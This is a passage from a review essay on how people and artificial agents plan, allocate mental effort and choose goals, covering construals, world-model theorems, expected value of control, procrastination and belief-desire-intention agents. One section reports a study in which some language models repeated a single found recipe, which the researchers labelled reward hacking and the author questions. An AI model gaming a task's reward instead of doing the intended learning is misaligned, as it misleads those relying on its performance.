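People might also notice some obstacles more than others as a side effect of planning, because searching through possible routes in a complete model of the maze brings up some obstacles more often. Ho and colleagues compared their model, value-guided construal, with ten alternative predictors, including several based on search and on distance. On each of nine measures, leaving out value-guided construal caused the largest or second-largest loss of fit. This is good evidence that people simplify in roughly this way, but another predictor sometimes did as well or better,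 so they probably do other things too.

It is also unclear how people find a good construal, because knowing which obstacles matter seems to require having already planned with all of them. Ho and colleagues calculated their predictions by trying every possible set of obstacles, which for seven obstacles means planning 128 times. That would defeat the purpose of simplifying, and they don't claim that people do it. Perhaps people start with a rough plan and add an obstacle when they notice it is in the way.

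Once people have a construal, they may keep it for too long. *Rational Simplification and Rigidity in Human Planning*, a follow-up from 2023, concerns findings such as functional fixedness, in which people who see one use for an object fail to think of another. It proposes that people avoid two kinds of effort, representing details and switching to a different representation. Suppose a plan based on the old construal is worth 8, one based on a new construal is worth 9, and both construals have the same number of details. If the effort of switching subtracts 2, it is better to keep the old construal.

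In two online studies, with 377 and 294 adults, participants could plan using different kinds of simplified representation. A model that assumed people avoid both representing details and switching between representations explained when they planned well, when they planned badly and how long they took. If this is right, some rigidity is reasonable, because a better plan may not be worth the effort of rethinking the problem.

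### Do goals define the states themselves?

Someone who forms a construal selects from causes and effects that she could have represented in full. *States as goal-directed concepts* (Amir, Niv and Langdon, 2024) goes further and suggests that an agent's goals determine what its states are, so it has no ready-made set of states to select from.

Like Bowling and colleagues, they treat a goal as a preference over histories, which they call experiences. A policy makes some experiences more likely than others. If two such patterns of likelihood are equally good for the agent's goal, they belong to the same "telic state", from the Greek *telos*, an end or purpose. In symbols,

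$$\mathcal{S}_g=\Delta(\mathcal{H})/\!\sim_g$$

where Δ(ℋ) is the set of all probability distributions over experiences, and ∼*g* means "equally good for goal *g*". The formula divides the distributions into groups between which the agent has a preference and within which it has none.

Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, give the example of someone who can walk to the park by six routes. If she only wants to get there, all six are equally good and form one telic state. If she also wants coffee on the way, they form two telic states, one for the routes that pass her favourite café and one for those that don't. Reinforcement learning researchers usually describe a situation first and then say how good it is, but here the description depends on the evaluation from the start.

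The data that Amir, Niv and Langdon analyse test this claim only weakly. Rats smelled an odour and then poked their noses into one of two wells, which differed in how much sugar solution they gave or how soon they gave it. The researchers worked out which goal best fitted each rat's choices. These goals gave more weight to larger and earlier rewards than did goals fitted to simulated rats that chose at random, but any theory in which rats prefer to get more sugar sooner would predict this. More interestingly, the researchers also show that reaction times were related to telic state, but they show this for only one rat.

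The claim also doesn't easily explain knowledge that serves goals an agent has not yet adopted. Suppose the walker doesn't want coffee today but will tomorrow. She can plan tomorrow's walk only if she has learned which routes pass the café, even though that distinction doesn't matter to today's goal. The rats that learned to press for salt solution while thirsty had this kind of knowledge, since they pressed more once they were short of salt. They could not have done this if they had kept only the distinctions that mattered to their thirst.

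Amir and colleagues accept that grouping past experiences into telic states discards information that is irrelevant to the goal. Regrouping experiences when the goal changes is one way to recover it, and *Learning telic-controllable state representations* (Amir, Langdon and Tiomkin, 2024) gives an algorithm for something like this. In the paper's simulation, an agent moves along a line and wants to end up in one region and avoid another. When the desired region moves further away, the agent can no longer reach it with a small change to its policy, so the algorithm adds an intermediate telic state that the agent can reach first.

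But to know that the new state is within reach, the agent must know where each policy is likely to take it, and this knowledge can't depend on the goal that has just changed. Amir and colleagues assume that the agent already has a model of its environment and don't address how it learns one. Their theory is easier to defend as a result, but it also claims less. Goals may determine how an agent groups situations when it plans, while a more lasting world model keeps distinctions that no current goal requires.

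### Why an agent with many goals needs a world model

How much such a model must contain depends on how many goals the agent may have to pursue. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent that is good enough at a wide range of multi-step goals must have learned a world model. They use the term to mean an estimate of the environment's transition probabilities, but other researchers use it differently. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists video generators and learned simulators among the term's meanings, and adds that a world model need not capture everything about the environment.

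The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states, in which the agent can get from any state to any other and the probability that an action leads from one state to another never changes. The agent can see which state it is in, has at least two actions, and always does the same thing given the same history and goal. Each goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as "reach the door, then press the button", or a choice between such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

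The theorem also assumes that the agent is competent. For every goal up to depth *n*, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best chance that any policy could achieve. Anyone who can observe what the agent would do for each goal can then estimate a transition probability *P* with an error of at most

$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a transition with a probability of 0.5 and an agent that always does as well as possible, the error is at most 0.1 at depth 51 and 0.05 at depth 201. An agent with only a tenth of the best possible success rate (δ = 0.9) must also have the probability right to within 0.1 if it maintains that rate up to depth 501. But for a rare transition, with a probability of 0.01, the limit at depth 51 is about 0.02, twice the probability itself, so even a perfect agent at that depth may know almost nothing about it.

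The proof gives the agent a choice between two bets. Suppose a lever delivers food 30% of the time, and an observer wants to learn this rate just by watching the agent. The observer gives the agent the goal of either turning left and then getting food from at most *k* of its next ten presses, or turning right and then getting food from more than *k*. When *k* is 2, the second bet is better, with a 62% chance of success, so a perfect agent turns right. When *k* is 3, the first is better, with a 65% chance, so it turns left. The agent switches at 3 out of 10, which gives an estimate of 30%. It could not have made these choices reliably without some information about how often the lever delivers food.

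Agents need a world model because they have to put several steps together, so an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action is an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can behave optimally without its behaviour revealing anything about the transition probabilities.

They also tested agents that were less reliable than the theorem requires, training them in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the guarantee did not apply to them. Even so, the average error in the recovered model was low, and it shrank as the agents became able to handle longer goals.

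*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) relaxes other assumptions of the theorem, extending it to agents that choose partly at random and to environments that agents can only partly observe. For the theorem to apply to agents that choose partly at random, they must achieve more than half of the best possible success rate. The paper also shows that the theorem holds with a smaller range of goals.

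The theorem shows that the agent's behaviour contains enough information to reconstruct the transitions, but not that the agent plans. The agent might not store the transitions separately or use them to work out consequences. For example, an agent could meet the theorem's conditions without planning if it looked up the right action for every goal and history in an enormous table. The theorem therefore leaves open whether a competent agent relies on model-based or model-free control, though it implies that a model-free agent with enough skills must have picked up the same information in some form.

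The theorem also takes the states as given, an assumption that Amir and colleagues question. The two views are compatible if the range of possible goals determines how finely an agent must divide up the world. Someone who will only want to reach the park can treat all the routes as one, but she needs to tell them apart if she may later want coffee, shade or a shorter walk. The goals in the proof are much more demanding, and no rat or person is likely to be good at all of them. The theorem helps to explain why general knowledge is useful to animals, but the evidence that they have it comes from experiments such as those on latent learning.

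## How much thought and effort a goal receives

In Ho and colleagues' account of planning, each obstacle a person keeps in mind counts against her plan, so she does best to ignore the ones that don't matter. She also has to decide how hard to think. Psychologists study this decision as the allocation of cognitive control, where cognitive control means directing attention, memory and thought towards a goal when other responses are easier or more habitual. The standard example is the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of the ink a word is printed in. When the word "green" appears in red ink, they are slow to answer "red" because they read the word automatically and have to override that response.

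### The expected value of control

Shenhav, Botvinick and Cohen (2013), in *The expected value of control*, propose that the brain chooses how to apply control by working out what it is worth. A "control signal" has an identity, such as "name the colour" or "read the word", and an intensity. Its expected value in a given state is

$$\text{EVC}(\text{signal},\text{state})=\sum_i \Pr(\text{outcome}_i\mid \text{signal},\text{state})\cdot \text{Value}(\text{outcome}_i)-\text{Cost}(\text{signal})$$

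For each possible control signal, the brain multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results and subtracts a penalty for exerting control, which rises with the signal's intensity. It then picks the signal with the highest total.

Suppose a student can take a test with low or high effort. Low effort has a 0.6 probability of success and a disutility of 1, while high effort has a 0.9 probability of success and a disutility of 3. For a prize of 10, high effort is worth 0.9 × 10 − 3, or 6, and low effort is worth 5. For a prize of 4, high effort is worth 0.6 and low effort 1.4, so she should choose low effort. High effort is better only if the prize is above about 6.7, because it adds 0.3 to her probability of success and 2 to the disutility.

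Making the test harder can increase or decrease her effort. If her chances fall to 0.2 with low effort and 0.7 with high effort, a prize of 10 makes high effort worth 4 and low effort only 1, so she has more reason to try hard than before. If they fall to 0.05 and 0.15, both options have negative value and she should give up. Difficulty affects her effort only by changing how much trying harder improves her chances. *Expectations of reward and efficacy guide cognitive control allocation* reports two studies that tested this. People performed best when they expected both a larger reward and a closer link between their effort and getting it.

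Shenhav and colleagues define the value of an outcome as its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best control signal available afterwards. For example, a student might work hard on a practice test that carries no prize, because it improves her chances on the real one.

Shenhav and colleagues propose that the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, selects the signal and that other areas, mainly the lateral prefrontal cortex, carry it out. Some of the evidence comes from patients who had part of the cingulate region removed. Before the operation, they handled a conflicting trial faster if the previous trial had also been conflicting, as if they had already increased their control. After the operation, this effect was gone.

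Single-neuron recordings in these patients showed more firing when one conflicting trial followed another. Earlier brain scans had shown the reverse, with the most activity when a conflicting trial followed an easy one. Shenhav and colleagues interpret the neurons' firing as setting the level of control and the activity in the scans as detecting the need for it. Their theory allows both patterns, so neither could have counted against it.

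Incentives change what kind of control people apply as well as how much. According to *Neurocomputational mechanisms underlying the distinct motivational influences of reward and punishment*, people tend to speed up when they earn rewards for good performance, and to become slower and more accurate when they incur penalties for bad performance.

### Do people avoid mental work?

The theory depends on agents preferring to exert less control, all else being equal. Psychologists had assumed this for decades, usually by analogy with physical effort. Hull's "law of less work" held that an animal learns to choose the less laborious of two equally rewarded actions. In *Decision Making and the Avoidance of Cognitive Demand*, Kool, McGuire and colleagues (2010) ran six experiments to test whether the law also applies to mental effort.

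In the first, 43 people chose between two decks of cards on each of 500 trials. Each card showed a number, and people had to say whether it was less than five if it was blue, or whether it was even if it was purple. The colour matched the previous trial's 90% of the time in one deck and only 10% of the time in the other, so people who chose the second deck usually had to switch tasks. Nobody told them about this difference. On average they chose the easier deck on 68% of trials, and 36 of the 43 chose it more often than the other.

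Participants probably didn't choose the easier deck to finish sooner, because the experimenters had told them that the session would last an hour whatever they did. Avoiding mistakes is also an unlikely motive, since the 14 people who made proportionally more errors on the easier deck still chose it 80% of the time. A wish to please the experimenters is unlikely too, because the 12 people who said they had noticed no difference between the decks chose the easier one 71% of the time.

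The preference was moderate and sensitive to incentives, and some people didn't have it at all. Kool and Botvinick (2014) cite these experiments and two other studies from 2010 as evidence that people exert control robustly only when they have something to gain from it, as one would expect if control has a cost.

### Higher stakes, more planning

If model-based control takes more mental effort, people should use it more when more is at stake. Kool, Gershman and Cushman (2017) tested this in *Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Multiple Reinforcement-Learning Systems*, using a variant of the two-step task. Each trial begins in one of two starting states. Both states offer a choice of two spaceships, and each spaceship always flies to the same one of two planets. Both planets can be reached from either state. Each planet gives points, and the number of points drifts over time. A planner that finds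 a high-scoring planet from one starting state can also head there from the other, while a model-free learner has to learn which spaceship to choose separately in each state. On some trials, a cue indicated that all rewards would be multiplied by five.

They measured planning with a weight that runs from 0 for wholly model-free choices to 1 for wholly model-based ones. When they let every parameter of their learning model vary with the stakes, the median weight among 98 people was 0.65 at low stakes and 0.87 at high stakes. In a second experiment, 100 people did the original two-step task with the same cues, and the stakes had no reliable effect on planning. These participants did choose the option they valued more with greater consistency when the stakes were high, so they had not ignored the cues.

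The likely reason is that planning barely increases earnings in the original task. *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Kool, Cushman and Gershman, 2018) reports that the correlation between model-based control and earnings was 0.10 in that task, which is indistinguishable from zero, and 0.55 in the new one. People therefore seem to consider how much they would gain from planning, rather than planning harder whenever the stakes are high. But the tasks differ in other ways, and many people misunderstand the original one, which makes its planning score unreliable. The contrast between the two experiments is therefore weaker evidence than the stakes effect itself.

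*Need for cognition does not account for individual differences in metacontrol* found the stakes effect again. Its data were about seven million times more likely if stakes affect planning than if they don't. In blocks where people also had to keep relearning the structure of the task, the data were still 19 times more likely if stakes affect planning. How much people generally enjoy thinking did not explain the differences between them.

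The stakes effect is hard to explain with Daw, Niv and Dayan's proposal that the less uncertain system takes control. Multiplying every reward by five makes neither system's predictions more accurate, so under their proposal it should not change which system is in control.

A cost-benefit account must explain how the brain decides whether thinking is worthwhile, since that decision also takes thought. Kool and colleagues suggest in their 2018 review that the brain learns from experience, without planning, how much reward each system tends to bring after subtracting its costs. Consistent with this idea, *When models matter* (2026) found that people were more model-based in a later test if their starting states had often alternated during training than if they had mostly repeated. When starting states alternate, only a planner can apply what it has just learned from one to the next.

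High stakes do not improve every kind of choice. In *High stakes slow responding, but do not help overcome Pavlovian biases*, people took longer to respond when more was at stake, but were no better at resisting the tendency to act when they might be rewarded and hold back when they might be punished.

### Vigour and dopamine

An agent also has to decide how fast to act. Yael Niv, Nathaniel Daw, Daphna Joel and Peter Dayan proposed in 2007 that an animal balances the cost of haste against the cost of delay. In a simplified form, acting after a delay of τ seconds costs

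$$C(\tau)=\frac{a}{\tau}+\bar{R}\,\tau$$

The first term is the exertion of acting quickly, and *a* sets how steep it is. In the second, *R̄* is the average reward the animal earns per second, which is what it gives up by being slow. The total is lowest at

$$\tau^{*}=\sqrt{a/\bar{R}}$$

When *a* is 4 and the average reward is 1 per second, a rat should take 2 seconds over a lever press. If the average reward rises to 4, it should take 1 second. The rat loses the same average reward for each second of delay, whatever it is doing, so a richer environment should speed up all its actions, even those unrelated to food. Hunger should also speed them up, because it makes the available food worth more. The theory thus explains why a general drive like Hull's would be useful to the animal.

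Niv and colleagues suggested that the slowly changing background level of dopamine represents the average reward rate. In *Brain mechanisms underlying apathy*, Le Heron, Holroyd and colleagues (2018) likewise distinguish fast dopamine signals from slower ones. They write that the fast signals, which last a fraction of a second, carry prediction errors, and that researchers think the slower ones regulate how vigorously an animal acts and thinks.

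In a 2020 study of mental effort, Andrew Westbrook and colleagues offered people a choice between more money for a harder memory task and less money for an easier one. They used a brain scan to measure each person's capacity to make dopamine in the striatum. People with a higher capacity were more willing to take on the harder task. Methylphenidate, a stimulant that raises dopamine levels, increased willingness mainly in people with a low capacity. Eye movements and choices together suggested that the drug made people give more weight to the money relative to the effort. The drug may therefore get someone to work harder without making the work any easier, though the study used only one kind of memory task.

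### Apathy

Some patients lose the willingness to exert themselves. Le Heron and colleagues define apathy as a syndrome of impaired motivation that reduces goal-directed behaviour. It affects about half of people with Alzheimer's disease, perhaps 30% of those with Parkinson's disease and up to 90% of those with progressive supranuclear palsy, a rarer degenerative disease. These estimates vary a lot with how doctors assess apathy.

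A woman with disease of the brain's small blood vessels used to read, knit and sew her daughter's clothes, but now she mostly watches television. When asked in a published interview what stops her reading, she answers "Absolutely nothing" and adds that a screen is easier than a book. Her mood is good, she laughs about annoying her husband, and she enjoys the cinema when her daughter takes her. So she can still enjoy things, but she doesn't seek them out.

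The expected value of control can explain in several ways why someone like her would stop trying hard. In the student's example with a prize of 10, high effort was worth 6 and low effort 5. If the prize were worth only 5 to her, high effort would be worth 1.5 and low effort 2. If the prize were still worth 10 but both effort costs doubled, high effort would be worth 3 and low effort 4. She would stop trying hard in either case, and also if she believed that trying harder made little difference to her chances. A clinician would have to vary the reward, the effort and the odds separately to tell which explanation was right.

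The formula leaves out the possibility that a patient correctly judges reading to be worth the effort and still doesn't pick up the book. Le Heron and colleagues allow for this by separating the system that values outcomes from a mediating system that turns values into action. Across many different diseases, apathy is associated with damage or altered activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, the medial orbitofrontal cortex and the ventral striatum. These areas take part in both valuing and mediating, so the location of the damage doesn't show which has failed.

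### Why should thinking cost anything?

Thinking burns little extra energy compared with running, so something else must explain why it takes effort. Robert Kurzban and colleagues argued in 2013 that a task feels effortful to the extent that the person could be doing something better with the same mental resources. Another explanation is that working memory holds little, and planning fills it. In an experiment by Ross Otto and colleagues, people who had to remember two numbers while doing the two-step task relied on model-free control and showed almost no planning. A third explanation is that two tasks interfere with each other if they use the same pathways in the brain, so people need cognitive control to hold one back while they do the other.

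| Explanation | What should make the same task more costly | What should make no difference |
|---|---|---|
| Lost opportunity | A more valuable alternative | Whether the alternative resembles the task |
| Limited capacity | Anything else that fills the same store | How valuable the alternative is |
| Interference | A second task with the same stimuli or responses | A second task that shares nothing with the first |

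The card experiment fits an explanation based on interference well. For half of the numbers, the two tasks have opposite answers. The correct answer for a blue 3 is "yes", because it is less than five, and for a purple 3 it is "no", because it is odd. After a switch, people therefore often had to suppress the answer that the previous task would have required. A simple capacity limit explains the results less well. People made errors on under 3% of trials with either deck, so they were not close to their limit, and using spare capacity should have no drawback.

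Lost time can't be the only reason people avoid effort, since they preferred the easier deck even when they believed the session would last an hour whichever deck they chose. But someone who thinks people avoid effort because it keeps them from doing other things could reply that the switching in the harder deck left less room for daydreaming.

The numbers in Otto's experiment both filled working memory and competed with the main task, so the result doesn't separate the effect of limited capacity from that of interference. It also doesn't show that planning is unpleasant, since the participants may have been unable to plan rather than unwilling. The stakes experiment is better evidence of unwillingness, because people planned more when planning earned them more.

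A change to that experiment could test the idea that people limit their planning only because it takes time they could spend earning rewards. The original experiment mixed high and low stakes at random, so a high-stakes trial raised the benefit of planning without changing the average reward rate. If the experimenters multiplied every reward by five for a whole session, both the benefit of planning and the reward lost by taking longer would be five times as large. If the idea is right, people should plan no more than before. If a fixed aversion to effort limits their planning instead, they should plan more.

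### Thinking budgets in reasoning models

Reasoning models are language models that write a long intermediate text before they answer. The length of that text roughly measures how much thought a problem gets, and longer text takes more computing time. A developer or user can often control the length by capping the number of words or choosing a level of effort. Otherwise, the model's training determines where it stops.

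Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) showed in *s1* that such a control can be crude. When their model was about to finish thinking, they blocked the marker that ends the reasoning and inserted the word "Wait". The model then kept reasoning and sometimes corrected itself. This raised its score on a set of difficult competition problems from 50% to 57%, so it had been stopping too early on some of them.

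Models also think too much about easy problems. In *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, Xingyu Chen and colleagues found that one model worked out the sum in the title 13 times before answering. Across easier problems, the first solution was usually correct and later ones added little.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite pattern using puzzles of adjustable size. Models wrote more as the puzzles grew, but they wrote less near the size at which they began to fail completely, although they were still well below their length limit. Critics replied that some of the larger puzzles had no solution and that others needed answers too long to write out.

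A model may be right to write less on a hopeless puzzle, just as the student with chances of 0.05 and 0.15 did best to give up. Showing that a model thinks too little requires showing that more thought would have helped, as Muennighoff and colleagues did. These findings come from models of 2024 and 2025, and newer models may divide their effort better.

All three studies varied how hard the problems were or how long the model thought, but none varied how much a correct answer was worth. The usual training gives a model little reason to adjust its effort to that value. If every correct answer earns the same reward, perhaps with a small penalty for length, the value of success in Shenhav and colleagues' formula is constant. A model trained this way can learn how much an extra page of reasoning tends to improve its chances on a given kind of problem, but the reward doesn't train it to reason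 longer about a medical dose than about an equally hard quiz question. When its effort matches the stakes, a person may have chosen the setting, or the model may have learned from human writing that some questions call for care. Experimenters could test whether a model adjusts its own thinking to the stakes by giving it the same problems with rewards that sometimes count five times as much, as Kool, Gershman and Cushman did with people. They would have to control for the prompt's wording, since motivating language can change a model's answers by itself.

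## How goals are chosen, kept and given up

The people in Kool, Gershman and Cushman's experiment planned harder when more points were at stake, but the experimenters had given them the goal of earning points. Outside the laboratory, people have to find goals for themselves, choose among them and decide when to stop pursuing them. At some point the runner decided to run a marathon, and eventually she will finish it, give up or lose interest.

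### How motives produce goals

*Motivated Behaviour for Goal Adoption* (Luck and d'Inverno, 1998) uses greed to show how motivations differ from goals. Greed isn't a goal, because it doesn't describe a state of the world to bring about. But it can be an agent's reason for adopting the goal of robbing a bank, if the agent's other motivations allow it. Luck and d'Inverno call an agent autonomous if it generates its own goals from motivations instead of taking them all from someone else.

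Each motivation has a strength, which may change over time. The agent also has a store of goals it knows about. It scores them by how much they would do for its motivations, given the goals it already has, and adopts the best. Suppose robbing a bank would satisfy greed by 8 points but set back the agent's safety by 10, while asking for a pay rise would satisfy greed by 3 and set back safety by 1. The agent asks for the pay rise, which scores 2 against −2. If its greed doubles in strength, the robbery scores 6 and the pay rise 5, so it robs the bank. (Luck and d'Inverno leave the exact scoring open.)

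An agent that generates its own goals can end up with more of them than it can think about. Norman (1997), in *Motivation-based direction of planning attention in agents with goal autonomy*, attaches an alarm to each waiting goal so that the agent plans only for the few most pressing ones. In his simulated warehouse, a goal such as tidying a room can wait until it becomes urgent. The design closely resembles Simon's queue of goals with a mechanism for interruptions.

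Luck and d'Inverno's agent picks from goals it already knows, so their account doesn't explain how the agent came to think of a goal such as robbing a bank. The agent also needs to know in advance how much each goal would satisfy a motivation. That is hard to predict when the motivation is curiosity, since the agent doesn't yet know what it will find.

### Choosing goals by learning progress

One way for a curious agent to choose goals is to prefer those at which it is improving. Its learning progress is the rate at which its performance changes. Suppose a child catches a ball 95% of the time, just as she did last week. She has never managed to juggle five balls, but with three she has gone from succeeding 30% of the time to 50%. Her learning progress is zero for catching and for juggling five balls, so she should practise with three. An agent that sought out whatever it was worst at predicting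 might watch random static on a screen forever. One that followed learning progress would turn to something else, because its predictions of the static would never improve.

Performance can be a poor guide to progress, though. Someone trying to open a combination lock keeps failing until she finds the right combination, but each failure rules out a wrong one. Molinaro, Colas and colleagues call this hidden improvement latent learning progress. In *Latent Learning Progress Drives Autonomous Goal Selection in Human Reinforcement Learning* (2024), they tested whether people use it to choose goals.

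In one experiment, 175 students played apprentices in an alchemy game. On each of 144 trials, they picked one of six potions to make, put ingredients into a cauldron in order, and saw whether the flask filled up. Four of the potions took two ingredients and two took four. With four ingredients to choose from, there were 12 possible recipes for a two-ingredient potion and 24 for a four-ingredient one. Some recipes built on others. The students earned nothing extra for making potions, and they did not know that they would later be tested on all the recipes.

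The researchers measured how far a person was from solving a potion as

$$d=1-\frac{\text{recipes tried}}{\text{recipes possible}}$$

which drops to 0 once the person finds the recipe. Suppose a student has tried 9 of the 12 recipes for the green potion and 6 of the 24 for the red one, without success. Her ordinary learning progress is zero for both. But her distance is 0.25 for green and 0.75 for red, so if she wants to solve something soon, she should pick green.

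Molinaro and colleagues compared five models of the students' choices. All five included how often a student had succeeded with each potion. The best model added only the distance from a solution and received an average weight of 0.63 across students. A model that also took account of how the recipes were related received 0.22, and one with ordinary learning progress received 0.12. On average, students preferred potions that they had rarely succeeded with but were close to solving.

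People may simply have stuck with whatever they were doing. The more recipes someone tries for one potion, the shorter the distance to it gets, so stubbornness would look like an interest in latent progress. Adding a tendency to repeat the last choice improved the models' fit but did not change which one did best. The measure also depends on having a short list of possible recipes to work through, and it is unclear what would replace that list for a goal like learning the cello.

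### Agents that set their own goals

In a 2022 survey, Cédric Colas and colleagues call an artificial agent "autotelic" if it sets its own goals and rewards itself for reaching them. Such an agent picks a goal, tries to reach it, scores the attempt with that goal's reward function, and uses the score to improve a policy that takes the goal as an input. It may pick goals at random, or a separate teacher program may propose challenging ones. It may also choose goals based on its learning progress. CURIOUS, a 2019 system by Colas and others, favors goals on which performance is changing, whether improving or declining, so the agent returns to goals it has begun to forget.

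Inventing worthwhile goals is harder than choosing among them. Some researchers leave the inventing to a language model, assuming it has learned from human writing what people find interesting. *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to propose new tasks and write the code for them. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (Nachkov and colleagues, 2025), the agent writes its own next task in ordinary language and keeps notes in files. However, complex goals take a long time to learn if the agent starts each one from scratch. *HERAKLES* (2025), in which the goals are given, addresses this by turning what the agent has mastered into skills it can reuse.

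Agents in these systems set goals because a designer built in a goal-setting step. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) omits that step in a stricter test of whether language-model agents take up activities of their own in an unfamiliar simulated world.

*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) tests the assumption that language models choose goals as people would. Five models each played a text version of the alchemy game 50 times. One of them, Centaur, had extra training on data from psychology experiments.

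| Who chose the potions | Correct when choosing freely | Correct on the final test | Repeated the last potion |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 64% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 99% | 53% |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 22% | 93% |
| Qwen3 32B | 68% | 19% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7% | 16% | 93% |
| Centaur | 26% | 17% | 35% |

GPT-5 and Qwen3 usually found one recipe and kept making that potion, so they did well until the test asked for the others. When the researchers prompted GPT-5 to reason step by step, its score rose to 99% when choosing freely but only to 32% on the test. Molinaro and colleagues call this reward hacking. That seems a little harsh, since repeating a success isn't a mistake when nothing in the task requires learning the other recipes. But it is a different choice from the one most people made, and a system that relied on such a model to choose what to learn next would not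 learn much. (Eight of the 175 people did something similar, and their scores also fell on the test.)

Gemini came closest to people, though even its runs varied less than people did. These models are from 2025, and later ones may choose differently. When GPT-5.4 played on a website like the one people had used, it also tended to repeat itself, even when its recipe was wrong.

### From weighing a goal to pursuing it

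An agent may value things differently when choosing a goal than when pursuing it. O'Reilly, Hazy and colleagues (2014), in *Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain*, propose that the brain is either selecting a goal or engaged in pursuing one. During selection, a person carefully weighs the benefits and costs of her options. Once she is pursuing a goal, progress towards it dominates what she finds rewarding. They suggest that each step forward releases dopamine, which keeps her going and makes other options matter less. Someone on a plane may therefore play solitaire for hours, although she would never have ranked it highly beforehand.

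O'Reilly and colleagues think this division makes sense because nobody can give a plan a fair try while constantly second-guessing it. The brain still keeps a more balanced account in the background. A bad film may hold a viewer's attention to the end, but she will remember that it wasn't worth the time, and that memory will influence her next choice.

In *Unraveling the Mysteries of Motivation* (2020), O'Reilly assigns the parts of this process to three loops between the frontal cortex and the striatum. The loop through the orbitofrontal cortex deals with outcomes, the one through the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex with plans, and the one through the anterior cingulate cortex with overall worth. Shenhav and colleagues gave the cingulate cortex a similar role, choosing how much control to exert.

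The theory treats procrastination as a normal result of the selection state, in which a person weighs each task's benefit against its effort. Suppose writing an essay has a benefit of 10 and takes effort worth 8, while tidying a desk has a benefit of 4 and takes effort worth 1. Subtracting effort from benefit leaves 2 for the essay and 3 for the desk, so the student tidies. If she did start the essay, progress would become rewarding in itself, and tidying would lose its appeal. *When do we experience effort?* describes a writer who spends 45 minutes on emails and tea before starting work on a manuscript, and is then absorbed in it all day.

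The best evidence suggests that procrastination arises after a goal has been selected. According to *Examining Procrastination Across Multiple Goal Stages*, procrastinators formed the same intentions to work as other people but followed through on them less, especially when the goal was far off. If procrastination came from judging the goal not worthwhile, they should have intended to do less work. O'Reilly and colleagues could reply that an intention to study next Tuesday isn't an engaged goal, and that the student has to select the goal again when Tuesday comes. But their two states then leave out an important third, in which a person has decided to act but hasn't started.

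*Does SMS-Support Make a Difference?*, a trial of online training against procrastination, describes the four phases of goal pursuit in the Rubicon model: weighing up a goal, planning when and how to work on it, acting while shutting out distractions, and judging the result. *Breaking Procrastination Down* uses this model to place procrastination between intention and action. It also separates starting from carrying on, and suggests that a small first step may help people start and that rewarding effort may help them carry on.

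Discounting could also explain the delay without any separate phases. Suppose an essay is worth 10 at the deadline, and its value before then is 10 divided by one plus the number of days left. Nine days ahead, the essay is worth 1, so the student chooses a film tonight worth 3. One day ahead, the essay is worth 5, and the student works on it. The procrastination study found that people's work sped up towards a deadline along a curve of this kind, and more steeply for procrastinators. But discounting alone doesn't explain why the writer finds the manuscript easy once she has begun. That part of O'Reilly's theory remains plausible, although the example of the writer is an anecdote and not a test.

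### What an intention adds to a desire

The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in the 1980s that explaining how people act over time requires intentions as well as beliefs and desires. As Zuppiroli, Longo and colleagues (2025) summarise his theory in *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency*, beliefs supply information, desires supply motivation, and intentions result from deliberation and directly cause action.

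Bratman's argument starts from the fact that people have little time to think. If the runner reconsidered every morning whether to run the marathon, she would spend much of her time on it and might change her mind whenever it rained. By forming an intention, she settles the matter and can think about other things. The intention also gives her new problems to solve, such as how to train and where to stay in Boston. And it limits her later plans, because she can no longer agree to be at a wedding in Chicago on the same day. A desire doesn't limit her plans in this way, since she can want to be at both the race and the wedding even though she can't sensibly intend to be at both.

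An agent with a settled intention and a few simple rules for reopening it avoids most of the thinking involved in deciding whether to reconsider. Including the effort of thinking in the agent's calculations would not make intentions unnecessary, because deciding whether to reconsider takes thought too. Cost-benefit accounts of planning face the same difficulty. The drawback of settled intentions is that the agent will sometimes carry on with a plan it would have dropped had it thought again. Bratman accepted this because he judged habits of reconsideration by how well they serve the agent overall, not on each occasion.

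### The belief-desire-intention loop

Computer scientists turned this theory into a design for software agents. One of the earliest was the Procedural Reasoning System of the 1980s, and Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff built on it to develop a more practical version. Such an agent repeats roughly the following steps, here for a robot that delivers things in an office:

1. It observes its surroundings and updates its beliefs. The coffee machine is free, and someone in room 4 has asked for coffee.
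2. It works out which desires it could act on. It could fetch the coffee, deliver the post or recharge its battery.
3. It removes options that conflict with its existing intentions, and commits to one of the rest. If it has already promised to deliver a parcel at noon, it skips anything that would make it late.
4. It looks in its library of plans for one that suits the new intention and the present circumstances.
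5. It carries out the next step of the plan.
6. It observes the result, drops any intention that it has achieved or can't achieve, and decides whether to reconsider the others. Then it starts again.

Rao and Georgeff kept the beliefs simple so that the robot could act quickly. Zuppiroli and colleagues explain that these agents hold beliefs only about the current state of the world, and that the beliefs can't take the form "either A or B" or "if A, then B". Plans count as a special kind of belief about how to bring about a future state. The robot still depends on its designer to have written a suitable plan.

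The loop also doesn't specify how often the robot should reconsider in step 6. If it reconsiders after every metre, it may never deliver the coffee, but if it never reconsiders, it may take the coffee to someone who has gone home.

### How often to reconsider

In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991), David Kinny and Michael Georgeff tested how often an agent should reconsider its plan. Their simulated agent moved around a grid and scored points by reaching holes, which appeared at random and vanished after a while. A "bold" agent finished its plan before it reconsidered, and a "cautious" one reconsidered after every step. Kinny and Georgeff varied how fast the world changed and how long planning took.

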